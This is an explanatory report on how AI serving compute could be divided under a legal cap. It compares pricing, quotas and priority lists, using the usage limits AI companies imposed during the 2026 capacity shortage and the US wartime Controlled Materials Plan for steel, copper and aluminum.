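# Rationing AI use under a cap on serving compute

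## What a cap on AI serving would leave to be divided

Rationing means dividing a good by a rule when people want more of it than there is. In artificial intelligence, the scarce good is computing power. If a law or an international agreement capped the total computing power used to run AI models for users, in one country or worldwide, some requests would have to be delayed, cut down or refused. Someone would have to choose among a hospital's scan readings, a student's questions, a bank's contract reviews and a defense ministry's intelligence summaries. Governments have faced the same problem with steel, electricity and gas. The basic answers are to let the price rise, hand out fixed amounts, or serve users in a published order of priority.

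The main rules on AI computing so far do not cover the computing power that goes into using a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a US executive order (since revoked) and Britain's emerging code of practice. All three attach duties only to the computing power that goes into making a model.

### Serving, tokens and GPU-hours

Training makes a model, and serving, which engineers call inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes the training of a leading model as a single burst of weeks or months, and serving as a continuous flow of queries that each use a fraction of a watt-hour. Operators cannot save tonight's unused chip time for tomorrow's peak, so a serving cap resembles a limit on electricity load more than a limit on a stock of fuel. Any rule for dividing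 it has to account for demand at busy hours as well as yearly totals.

AI serving can be measured in tokens or GPU-hours. A token is a piece of text that a language model reads or writes, about three-quarters of an English word, and token counts measure how much service users get. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, a measure of the computing needed to provide that service. A cap would more likely be set in GPU-hours, because inspectors can count chips. Chips differ in speed, so Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would convert all GPU-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

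The number of tokens a GPU-hour can produce depends heavily on the length of the requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the most concrete estimate. It models Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model, running on Nvidia racks of 72 chips, and corrects the theoretical figures against 111 real test runs. With requests of 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, one rack could generate about 400,000 tokens a second, or about 20 million per GPU-hour. The world's stock of these chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of that length, but only 500 million if each request had 128,000 tokens of input, because every new token requires a pass over everything before it. AI agents working through long documents or large bodies of code therefore use far more compute per token.

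Model size also affects the rate. Each parameter a model activates requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with a tenth of the active parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that an output token uses between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours depending on the model, a twentyfold range. A cap in GPU-hours therefore allows more tokens when users accept smaller models. Suppose everyone uses one large model, and then half the GPU-hours move to a model that needs a tenth as much GPU time per token. The same cap now yields 0.5 + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5 times as many tokens.

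How much users would lose by the switch depends on the task. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported a study in which small models running on local machines accurately answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries (one question and one answer), up from 48.7% a year earlier. That result doesn't show how well the models would handle long agentic work. A cap that counts only chips in data centers would also miss queries that run on laptops. Ansari points out an opposing trend, in which developers get better answers from a given model by using more computing for each answer, either sampling the model repeatedly or letting it reason for longer.

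### How much serving there is

Epoch AI reports that Google was handling about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products as of May 2026. It also cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers together, which is about 5 billion a second, or roughly 54,000 a day for each person on earth. Most of these tokens are probably text fed into models rather than text the models wrote. Litowitz and colleagues used a figure of only 125 tokens per person per day for mid-2024. The two estimates count different things, but that does not explain such a wide gap. Epoch AI finds that token volume is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold.

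Use is also very uneven. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to a report that Epoch AI cites. That is about 23 million per employee per day, more than 400 times the world average. A cap would restrict such heavy users first if it gave everyone an equal share, and perhaps last if it rationed use by price.

There is no good industry-wide figure for the share of AI companies' computing power that serves customers. The best single figure is in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which reports that at least 73% of one leading lab's compute spending in its 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers, leaving at most 27% for them. This seems to conflict with the estimate in *Photons = Tokens* that inference took 60–70% of AI electricity in 2024. The difference is probably due in part to definitions, since the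 electricity figure covers the whole industry and labs also run models for their own purposes. Dean and Larsen separate "serving customers", through apps, websites and programming interfaces, from internal inference, such as a company's own coding agents and the practice runs that feed training. Their sample disclosure, which uses illustrative numbers rather than company data, gives customers 19% of compute, or 51% in a version where companies slow their research.

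A cap's effect would depend heavily on where the law draws this line. In a 2026 filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. A cap on outside serving alone could therefore shift chips to research rather than idle them. Policing the boundary is difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could hold the error in a company's reported split to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat.

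### What the proposals would limit

Most plans to restrain AI target the research that a serving cap might aid, and few would cap serving. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) would have to move into a monitored site. Existing models would stay in service. MIRI's *Summary* gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples of permitted applications, without ranking them.

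Supply could still shrink under the draft, because a site must shut down if inspectors cannot verify its chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft, adds that if catastrophically dangerous models came to exist, serving itself would need monitoring, either to catch prohibited work such as weapons design or to confirm that chips run only approved models. This would determine which uses are lawful, but not how much capacity each lawful use gets.

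Two other plans limit speed rather than total compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists their ceilings as 10^19 FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, and 10^20 in the physicist Anthony Aguirre's plan. Aguirre's ceiling equals the peak output of about 140 of the racks in Epoch AI's model, and Miotti's about 14. Aguirre's limit, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, applies to the rate at which an AI system runs, so operators could serve more people by running more systems beneath it. Aguirre also describes a metered license, under which a user may run a set amount of inference before needing fresh permission. He presents it as a way to switch a model off, but it could equally enforce a quota under a cap on total compute.

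*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the opposite of a serving cap as its second option. Leading companies would be required to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, on outside customers and another 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause in development, and any compute that customers didn't use would sit idle. If the lab in Gan's paper is at all typical, a 70% minimum would give customers far more compute than they have now.

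Gan's own model comes closer to taking capacity away from users. It divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra safety work has to take compute from one of the other two. A "service budget" limits what customers can lose, in the main case to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive while AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. Taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers would get more than 63.5% of compute once that advance is complete. Below that level, the reverse is true. With a research share as high as the lab's accounts imply, the balance shifts toward taking compute from research, however much customers could use later. The budget protects customers only as a group, since the model does not distinguish between users such as hospitals and advertisers.

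Some proposals do limit the total. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would use a cap-and-trade scheme to reduce the computation used for AI deployment. In Plan A, the international agreement imagined in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, nations limit growth through tradable rights to compute. Both leave the division of compute to trading. None of these works allocates permitted serving to medicine, science, education, commerce, government or defense, or ranks one above another.

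Serving capacity can also fall short without a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list export controls on AI chips and limits on chip production among existing proposals. These measures are practical because advanced chip production depends on so few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require. Electric power is another constraint. In July 2025 Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and warned that permits were delaying construction by years. A ban on new data centers would also limit capacity. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, describe such a ban as a current policy idea in the United States but reject it because it does not directly address the dangers of AI.

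All three reduce supply but leave companies to decide how to divide it between research and users. Users may feel the effects much as they would feel those of a cap. Demand is growing about three times as fast as supply, so there may be a shortage even if nothing hinders building, and companies were already allocating scarce capacity in 2026.

### Price, quota and priority list

If nobody chooses another method, price will divide the capped supply. Suppose a cap allows 100 million GPU-hours a month, and at $3 an hour users want 150 million. Sellers raise the price and buyers drop out, beginning with those who would pay least, until demand falls to 100 million at a market-clearing price of, say, $5. Supplying an hour costs no more than before, so the extra $2 an hour, or $200 million a month, is scarcity rent, the income that goes to whoever holds a capped good because the cap raised its price.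 Cloud companies would keep it unless the state sold the rights itself. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of that scenario, quotes a passage set in 2032 in which the right to own one robot costs about $200,000, and Rodriguez and Cox describe the proceeds of its compute trading as paying for a citizens' dividend. Allocating by price is very convenient because no official needs to know what a request is for, but a bid reflects the bidder's means as well as need. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models for those willing to pay, and to move everyday users to smaller ones.

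A quota is a fixed amount for a person, an institution or a sector, and a ration is a quota for a person or household. The holder of a quota does not have to outbid anyone for it. But somebody has to set the amounts, and some people will lose out whether the starting point is headcount, past use or declared need. The reviewer of Plan A expects this to be the hardest part of the bargain between the United States and China, since a limit per head would reduce China's lead and the United States would object to one based on existing numbers. A quota in GPU-hours rewards a school for choosing a small model, but a quota in tokens gives it no reason to do so. If holders may sell what they do not use, the quota becomes a tradable permit and the market sets its price. If they may not, others would still pay for their spare hours, which makes diversion tempting. Diversion is the use or resale of capacity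 for a purpose other than the one it was granted for.

A priority list is a public ranking of uses or users, with operators cutting from the bottom when capacity runs short. It doesn't limit how much each user gets, so a hospital at the top gets all it asks for. That is useful in an emergency but becomes a weakness once many users have won a place in the top rank. The operator also has to know who is asking, and often why. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would record the account, the model and the number of tokens for each outside job, but not the text of requests from customers whose data the company does not retain. Ansari adds that requests arrive in great volume, often from programs rather than people, and that monitoring each one intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. An operator can therefore rank a hospital's account much more easily than it can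 rank the hospital's diagnoses above its billing letters. A government could also combine the three methods by setting aside a reserve for universities, letting them divide it by their own priority list, and selling the rest to the highest bidders.

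## How AI companies shared out scarce capacity in 2026

AI companies could not supply as much service as customers wanted in 2026, even though no law capped it. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. No public rule set which customers came first, so each company decided for itself. The year was the closest thing so far to a trial of a serving cap, but a large difference is that the companies could relieve the shortage by buying more chips, which a cap would forbid.

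### Tokens, rents and outages

The surge came mainly from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and use far more tokens than a chat does. OpenAI's API, which businesses use to connect their software to its models, handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, an Economist article, reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, quadrupled between January and March. It explains that supply lagged because the makers of chips, servers and cooling equipment had raised their capital spending by only half since 2024, while the five largest cloud companies had tripled theirs, and because TSMC needs two to three years to build a new factory.

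AI companies also hesitate to hold spare capacity. Anthropic owes about 80% of its $518 billion in computing commitments whether or not customers use the machines, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

Chip rents rose, though sources disagree on how steeply. Renting a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time, cost $4.08 an hour in early April, up from $2.75 two months before, according to an index kept by the data firm Ornn. By late April the index stood at $4.95, according to the investor Tunguz. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn figures showing that between January and late October rents rose 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip), 160% for the older H200 and 35% for the H100, which dates from 2022. Digital Citizen reports a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under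 $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Ornn tracks the spot market, where customers without a long contract compete for leftover capacity, so its figures probably swing more.

The rise in rents for old chips is the clearest sign of a real shortage. Before late 2025, the industry expected H100 and H200 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

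Service also became less reliable. Anthropic's API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, so it was down for about 23 hours. Software companies typically promise 99.99%, which would have allowed 13 minutes of downtime. During April the outages averaged around half an hour a day. Outages also ration capacity, although nobody chooses them, and they cut off urgent and trivial work alike. The software company Retool moved its agent product to OpenAI because of the outages, even though its founder thought Anthropic's model was better.

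### Prices, limits and refusals

Toward the end of 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. The length of the contract may matter as much as the price, because a start-up that can pay for this month's chips may be unable to promise three years of payments. Some suppliers in China wanted even longer contracts. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* describes an October 2026 offer of H200 servers on five-year contracts, at a record 132,000 yuan a month each, with two months' deposit and two months' rent in advance.

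Companies that sell access to models were more reluctant to raise prices. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim explains that they preferred usage limits, which let everybody keep some access. They could not offer unlimited use on flat monthly plans, because a subscriber who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much.

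Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI made a fivefold cut to list prices in July and Anthropic took 20% off its Opus models in September, while downloadable open models won more of the traffic. Token prices can fall while chips are scarce because companies were getting more work out of each chip, but customers wanted still more. If a company has to turn customers away, its price is too low to clear the market, and it needs another way to limit demand. Anthropic could afford to charge less than the market-clearing price, since it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Some of that margin may be scarcity rent, though cheaper serving also contributed.

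On June 1, GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, began billing by tokens for its coding assistant, Copilot. Before then, a quick question could cost the same as an agent session of several hours. A business subscription still cost $19 a month per user and now included $19 of credits, but users who ran out of credits could no longer fall back on a cheaper model, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes*.

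Usage limits affected far more people than price rises did. Anthropic gives each subscriber one allowance for a five-hour session and another for the week. In late March it made the session allowance run down faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, but left the weekly one unchanged. In a notice reprinted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*, the company estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, and advised running heavy background jobs at quieter times. Anthropic also doubled allowances outside busy hours until March 28, according to PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers*. Together these measures worked like peak-hour electricity pricing, but changed how far an allowance went instead of the price. Some heavy users said they used up a five-hour session's allowance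 in 20 minutes.

Companies loosened their limits when they gained capacity. In May Anthropic took over all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Tennessee, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It doubled session allowances for its coding tool, Claude Code, and stopped applying the peak-hour rule to it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits*. In July OpenAI temporarily dropped its own five-hour limit for paying customers, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026).

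The relief was partial and temporary. OpenAI restored the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). Anthropic then announced a permanent 25% increase in weekly coding limits from September 14, but this replaced a temporary 50% increase, so limits fell by 17% (1.25 ÷ 1.5 = 0.83). The blogger Reece (2026) had to read the notice several times before realizing it was bad news.

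In November OpenAI admitted that it had been undercounting use of its new GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, subscribers used up their allowance 40% faster on the Astra model and 25% faster on Sol, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* reported. On Astra, the same allowance therefore covers about 71% as much work (1 ÷ 1.4). From December OpenAI also merged the allowances for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex into one, measured in tokens, which excludes only quick "Instant" chat, according to Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*. In TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, one subscriber reported using a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. On December 4 TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reported that quotas for subscribers to Google's Ultra plans had dropped by about 40% after a reset on December 1.

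These are quotas in the sense used earlier, but their holders often cannot tell how large they are. Users quoted by The AI Downside object less to the limits themselves than to being unable to predict them. The site collects complaints, so the users it quotes are hardly typical, but a school or clinic trying to plan a year's work would have the same problem.

Companies relied less on queues. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, Copilot users who hit the caps GitHub introduced on April 10 had to wait or switch to another model. Some providers also sold cheaper service to customers willing to wait.

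OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free computing power for coding and business tools. The Decoder reported that the app and website would close on April 26 and the API in September. This was the closest any company came to ranking uses, and OpenAI placed making videos below writing code.

Finally, companies turned away new customers. On April 20, GitHub (2026) stopped accepting new subscribers to Copilot's Student, Pro and Pro+ plans to protect service for customers who were already paying. It also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan, GitHub told users. Two days later, according to its documentation, it paused self-serve business sign-ups for organizations on its Free and Team plans. Individual plans reopened gradually from mid-June, as GitHub announced in *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). In late August,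 GitHub (2026) set out plans to reopen business and enterprise sign-ups with new billing terms.

Anthropic blocked outside tools that impersonated its own software to draw on flat-rate subscriptions. This was a small case of diversion, in which customers used a cheap allowance for work that Anthropic wanted to sell by the token.

### Who kept service and who lost it

Large customers with contracts generally did best. When GitHub tightened access to Copilot in April, its Enterprise customers appeared to be untouched, Business customers lost a little and individuals lost most, according to LeMagIT's *Copilot : GitHub restreint l’accès aux abonnés individuels*. Anthropic's peak-hour notice named the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not the Team and Enterprise plans that it sells to organizations. The pattern was similar for hardware. By April Amazon had nearly sold out access to its Trainium2 AI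 chips, and customers had already reserved much of the capacity of Trainium4, due the next year.

Being a large customer did not guarantee capacity, however. Google reportedly limited Meta's use of its Gemini models, which delayed some of Meta's projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*). Google competes with Meta and needs the same chips for its own products, and other buyers may also depend on suppliers that have other uses for their capacity.

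Subscribers came next, and those who paid more got better terms. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but kept their weekly limits. Limits for businesses that buy through the API also depend on their tier. After the SpaceX deal, Anthropic let its lowest tier send 500,000 tokens a minute to Opus models and its highest tier 10 million, according to Shrivastava, in *Anthropic hikes Claude usage limits for paid users post SpaceX compute deal*. The lowest tier's limit had been 30,000, so small developers gained the most proportionally, but they could still send only a twentieth as much as the largest.

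Free users got the least capacity, but companies didn't shut them out entirely. The free plan was the only one that didn't get the higher limits in May. GitHub kept its free plan open while turning away people who wanted to pay, including students. A free plan with a tight limit may cost a provider less than a $10 subscription whose owner runs agents all day. Cutting off free users would also have freed little capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access accounted for at most $640 million, or about 7%, of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides that split, which was the largest allocation of all.

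GitHub's pause on sign-ups and CoreWeave's three-year minimum both hurt small firms. None of these measures depended on the customer's line of work, so a rural clinic on a small plan ranked below an advertising agency with a large contract unless the clinic bought a higher class of service.

### How a provider ranks requests

Google's cloud business openly sells different classes of service, which *The "infinite capacity" myth* (de Guerre, 2026) compares to lanes on a road. Customers with critical applications reserve a block of capacity in advance and can pay for priority treatment of any use beyond it. Ordinary work runs on a standard pay-as-you-go service, while experiments and large batches run in the background in a flexible lane.

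*Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the clearest account of how software can enforce such an order. It describes a system of "token pools", in which each customer holds an entitlement to a share of a pool of chips. The entitlement covers tokens per second, memory for the text that the model is working on, and the number of requests running at once. Token counts alone would miss the extra chip time that long requests need. Every entitlement belongs to one of five classes.

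| Class | Capacity held for the customer | May use idle capacity? | In a shortage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Reserved, even when idle | Yes | Untouched | 1,000 |
| Guaranteed | Reserved | No | Untouched | 1,000 |
| Elastic | An average over time | Yes | Shrinks, and earns priority for later | 100 |
| Spot | None | Yes | Refused before elastic work shrinks | 1 |
| Preemptible | None | Yes | Stopped first, even in mid-request | 0.1 |

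The system ranks requests before they reach a chip, a step engineers call admission control. It first confirms that the customer's entitlement is active. If the customer has not set a maximum answer length, the system sets one so that it can budget for the worst case. It then checks that the customer does not already have too many requests running, and that the input plus the longest possible answer fits within the customer's remaining token allowance. If the pool is full, the request must also have a higher priority than the lowest-ranked request already running. The system immediately refuses a request that fails and suggests when to try again. When a request finishes, the system records what it actually used and updates the customer's standing.

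Priority starts from the class weight and changes with circumstances:

priority = class weight × 1/(1 + 2 × relative deadline) × 1/(1 + burst) × (1 + 4 × debt)

The relative deadline is how long the customer can wait for a response, divided by the average for the pool, so urgent work ranks higher. Burst measures how far the customer has recently gone over its share, and debt measures how far it has fallen short. An elastic customer who gets only half its entitlement builds up debt and moves up the order, which keeps it from being starved of capacity. Debt cannot exceed 1, so it can raise priority at most fivefold, too little to lift an elastic customer above a guaranteed one with the same deadline. Spot customers build up no debt, so they can wait indefinitely without moving up.

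When low-priority jobs already fill the chips, refusing new work does not help, so the design stops preemptible jobs partway, clears their memory and gives the space to someone else. The original user loses any work the software had not saved. This is tolerable for a batch of test data, but much less so for an agent several hours into a task.

Cunningham tested the design on one small server that could run 16 requests at a time. In the first experiment, two guaranteed customers and one spot customer together asked for capacity to run 22. The system refused 47% of the spot requests, and 99% of guaranteed requests began getting an answer within 1.2 seconds. Without admission control, the queue grew to 34 requests, and the 99th-percentile wait for an answer to begin exceeded 19 seconds for all customers.

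The second experiment cut capacity to 8 places, for which two elastic customers competed: a coding assistant that needed a response in half a second and a data-generation job that could wait 30 seconds. The assistant had no requests refused for low priority, while the data job had 317. As the data job's debt grew, the assistant's advantage narrowed from 4.6 times to 3.9 times. The first experiment somewhat overstates the system's benefit, because its baseline had no rate limits and most commercial providers already use them. Cunningham did not test the dedicated or preemptible classes, or a pool spread over many servers.

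Even so, the tests suggest that fairly simple software can enforce a ranking. The formula works the same way no matter who gets the top class. A provider can sell that class to whoever pays, as Google does, and a government could require the same provider to give it to hospitals.

### Access lists chosen by the companies

Paying was not always enough to get access to a model. In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally skilled at finding and repairing security flaws in software, and offered it only to a select few companies. OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with reportedly similar abilities, through its Daybreak initiative. Attackers could also use such models to find flaws, so the companies wanted trusted organizations to make repairs first. According to The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026), OpenAI also released GPT-6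 Astra in September first to "a limited set of organizations" through a Daybreak program, while most paying customers waited.

These were priority lists, and a private company chose who was on them. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Leicht says they left out cybersecurity start-ups, firms that install and run other companies' computer systems, and the governments of American allies. The partners on the Mythos list were American corporations. Leicht accepts that the security concerns are genuine, but argues that denying start-ups the best models slows innovation, and that countries without access could end up poorer and less safe than those with it.

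Leicht also expects security limits and scarce compute to reinforce each other. Software companies used to welcome every new buyer because another copy cost them almost nothing. But each new user of a leading AI model takes chip time from someone else, so a provider has less to gain from vetting a foreign ministry or an unknown start-up. Once the US government helps decide who is safe to serve, it may also use access as leverage in trade disputes. The exclusions of 2026 do not prove that this forecast will come true.

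Waiting also does less harm if good substitutes arrive soon. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But Leicht argues that rivals, especially attackers and defenders, need the best model available, not just a good one. That is persuasive for a bank defending its network against someone with a newer model, but much less so for a school that wants help marking essays. Leicht proposes that the countries left out offer American companies cheap energy for data centers in return for contracts that guarantee access to the newest models. These countries could cut off the power if the companies broke the contracts.

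## Priority orders in the United States, from wartime steel to AI services

In 2026, AI companies chose their own preferred customers. The US government has had the power to override a company's choice of customers for most of the time since June 1940, when Congress let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private and export orders. Officials have since used such powers on steel, copper, vaccines and baby formula, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use them on an AI company.

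### Why the wartime ratings lost their force

In the summer of 1940, the Army and Navy Munitions Board began to grade military orders from A-1 down to A-10. Procurement officers attached a grade to each contract, and the contractor copied the grade onto its own orders for parts and metal. A steel mill with too much work had to roll A-1 plates before A-2 plates, and both before ungraded civilian orders.

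Priority grades work well while the top grade is rare. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons a week and A-1 orders come to 30. Every A-1 buyer gets steel on time, while an A-5 buyer may wait for months and so has a strong reason to ask for an A-1. The officer who grants it loses nothing, because the delay falls on the buyers who move back in the queue. Once A-1 orders reach 130 tons, the mill can no longer use the grade to decide what to roll first, and 30 tons of A-1 orders will go unfilled whichever it chooses.

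The wartime ratings went much the same way. So many orders received an A-1 rating that the Board split the grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. The highest of these grades then filled up too. In June 1942 the Board added four grades above all the old ones, AA-1 to AA-4, and put AAA above those for emergencies. Officials later inserted an AA-2X grade. Each addition made the ratings somewhat more useful for a while, but it also demoted older orders that nobody had judged to be less important. An A-1-a order was near the front of the queue in 1941, but by the summer of 1942 it ranked below five other grades.

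Even without this inflation, a rating could not guarantee any steel. It ranked an order but did not limit its tonnage, and nobody compared the total tonnage of rated orders with what the mills could make. A buyer with a high rating could order early and stockpile, while a shipyard elsewhere had its hull plates but no valves. In July 1942 the Maritime Commission, which bought merchant ships, canceled a contract with the New Orleans boatbuilder Andrew Higgins for 200 cargo ships, citing the steel shortage.

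The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt had set up in January 1942 to direct industry, first tried to set an amount of metal for each factory. Under its Production Requirements Plan, compulsory from July, each large user of metal reported its stocks and needs, and the Board told it how much it could buy. The Board had to judge thousands of factories one at a time. A pump maker often could not say whether its pumps would go into a destroyer or a brewery, so officials could not easily tell which pump makers mattered most.

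### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had chaired the Munitions Board, designed the plan to start from the finished weapon and work backward. It began operating in the second quarter of 1943 and took full effect in July. It covered only steel, copper and aluminum, because nearly every war product needed at least one of them, and the division of those metals largely determined how much of everything else factories could make.

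Seven "claimant agencies" requested metal on behalf of all its users. They were the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, an office for aircraft production, the Lend-Lease Administration (which supplied allies), the Board of Economic Warfare (which handled other exports) and the Office of Civilian Supply. More agencies joined later. Each agency collected bills of materials from manufacturers, which listed the metal in every product, and multiplied those amounts by the number of units it planned to have made. If a tank needed 30 tons of steel and the Army wanted 1,000 tanks in a quarter, it would claim 30,000 tons.

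The Production Board's metal divisions then forecast the quarter's supply. A Requirements Committee that included the claimants compared the forecast with their total claims, and its chairman divided the metal among them. If the Army received 24,000 tons for tanks, for example, it could build 800 tanks, or take steel from its trucks to build more, but it could not assign itself a higher priority rating.

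Allotments then passed down the supply chain. The Army gave each tank maker a tonnage, a production schedule and an allotment number. A company with 3,000 tons might keep 1,800 for its own plant and pass 1,200 to the firms that made its turrets and tracks, which could divide their shares again. Nobody could pass on more than they had received. When a supplier placed an order with a mill, it quoted the allotment number, which entitled it to steel from the Army's share. Because the Board kept total allotments within the forecast supply, the mills could normally fill these orders.

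Some goods did not fit this chain. Makers of electric motors and bearings had so many customers that they could hardly collect a small allotment from each one, so the Board gave them metal directly. It also gave businesses standing permission to buy modest amounts for repairs and maintenance. Alongside these quotas, the Board kept priority ratings to set the order of deliveries and to divide parts that the plan did not cover.

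The main change under the plan was that an agency learned from the committee, before the quarter began, how much of its program it would have to give up. Buyers under the earlier ratings had discovered at the mill that a top grade was not enough to secure the material.

A serving cap would have an advantage over the 1940 ratings because officials would know the total to be divided. GPU-hours are also easier to count than dozens of shapes and alloys of steel. Estimating how much compute each use needs would be the hard part. A tank of a given design takes a predictable amount of steel, but the compute needed for a medical diagnosis or a research project varies widely. A health ministry could estimate its needs for routine scan reading fairly well, but a science agency would largely be guessing at its needs for the next quarter, and would have good reason to guess high.

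### How much the plan achieved

American war production rose enormously in the plan's first year, but so did the supply of aluminum.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw steel, million short tons | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| New aluminum, thousand short tons | 309 | 521 | 920 | 776 |
| Military aircraft | 19,400 | 47,800 | 85,900 | 96,300 |
| Munitions, $ billion at 1944 prices | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |

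The munitions figures come from Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked at the War Production Board. Between 1942 and 1943 munitions output rose by 90% on only 3% more steel. Much of the steel of 1942 had gone into new factories, shipyards and army camps, and as that construction slowed, more steel became available for weapons. New smelters also explain a good deal of the growth in aircraft production, so the gains can't all be credited to better allocation.

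Historians disagree over how much credit the plan deserves. The War Production Board's official history (1947) and R. Elberton Smith's history of the Army's economic mobilization (1959) treat it as what finally brought the scramble for metal under control. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff is more skeptical about wartime planning in general, and notes how late the plan arrived. Munitions output peaked in November 1943, within five months of the plan taking full effect, so most of the increase came before the plan was fully in place. Robert Cuff, a historian of business and government, stressed how heavily the plan relied on the record-keeping of large manufacturers, which could track thousands of parts through their suppliers.

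The improvement also had a much simpler cause, which was a cut in the military's program. In the autumn of 1942, economists at the Production Board warned that the program for 1943 was bigger than the economy could deliver, and in November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut it from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. No way of dividing supplies could have met the larger program. The plan probably helped most by keeping the smaller program in balance, so that hulls, engines and guns arrived together. The sceptics have the stronger case on total output, which new plant and government spending seem to explain better than the plan does.

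Civilians were represented in wartime planning but had little influence. Car makers sold 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943, because the Board had stopped civilian production in February 1942. In response to complaints in Congress that nobody powerful spoke for households, the Board turned the Office of Civilian Supply into a stronger Office of Civilian Requirements in 1943. Official statistics show that total consumer spending rose through the war even after inflation, but the economist Robert Higgs argues that they understate the rise in prices and so hide a fall in living standards. The plan controlled what factories could make, and a separate system of coupons limited household purchases.

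### DO and DX ratings today

Congress revived these powers in the Defense Production Act of September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The following year the government brought back the Controlled Materials Plan. The original Act had seven parts, or titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1953 Congress let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to fix prices and wages. A later provision bars price controls unless Congress authorizes them, so the President can give some customers priority but cannot alone limit the prices others pay.

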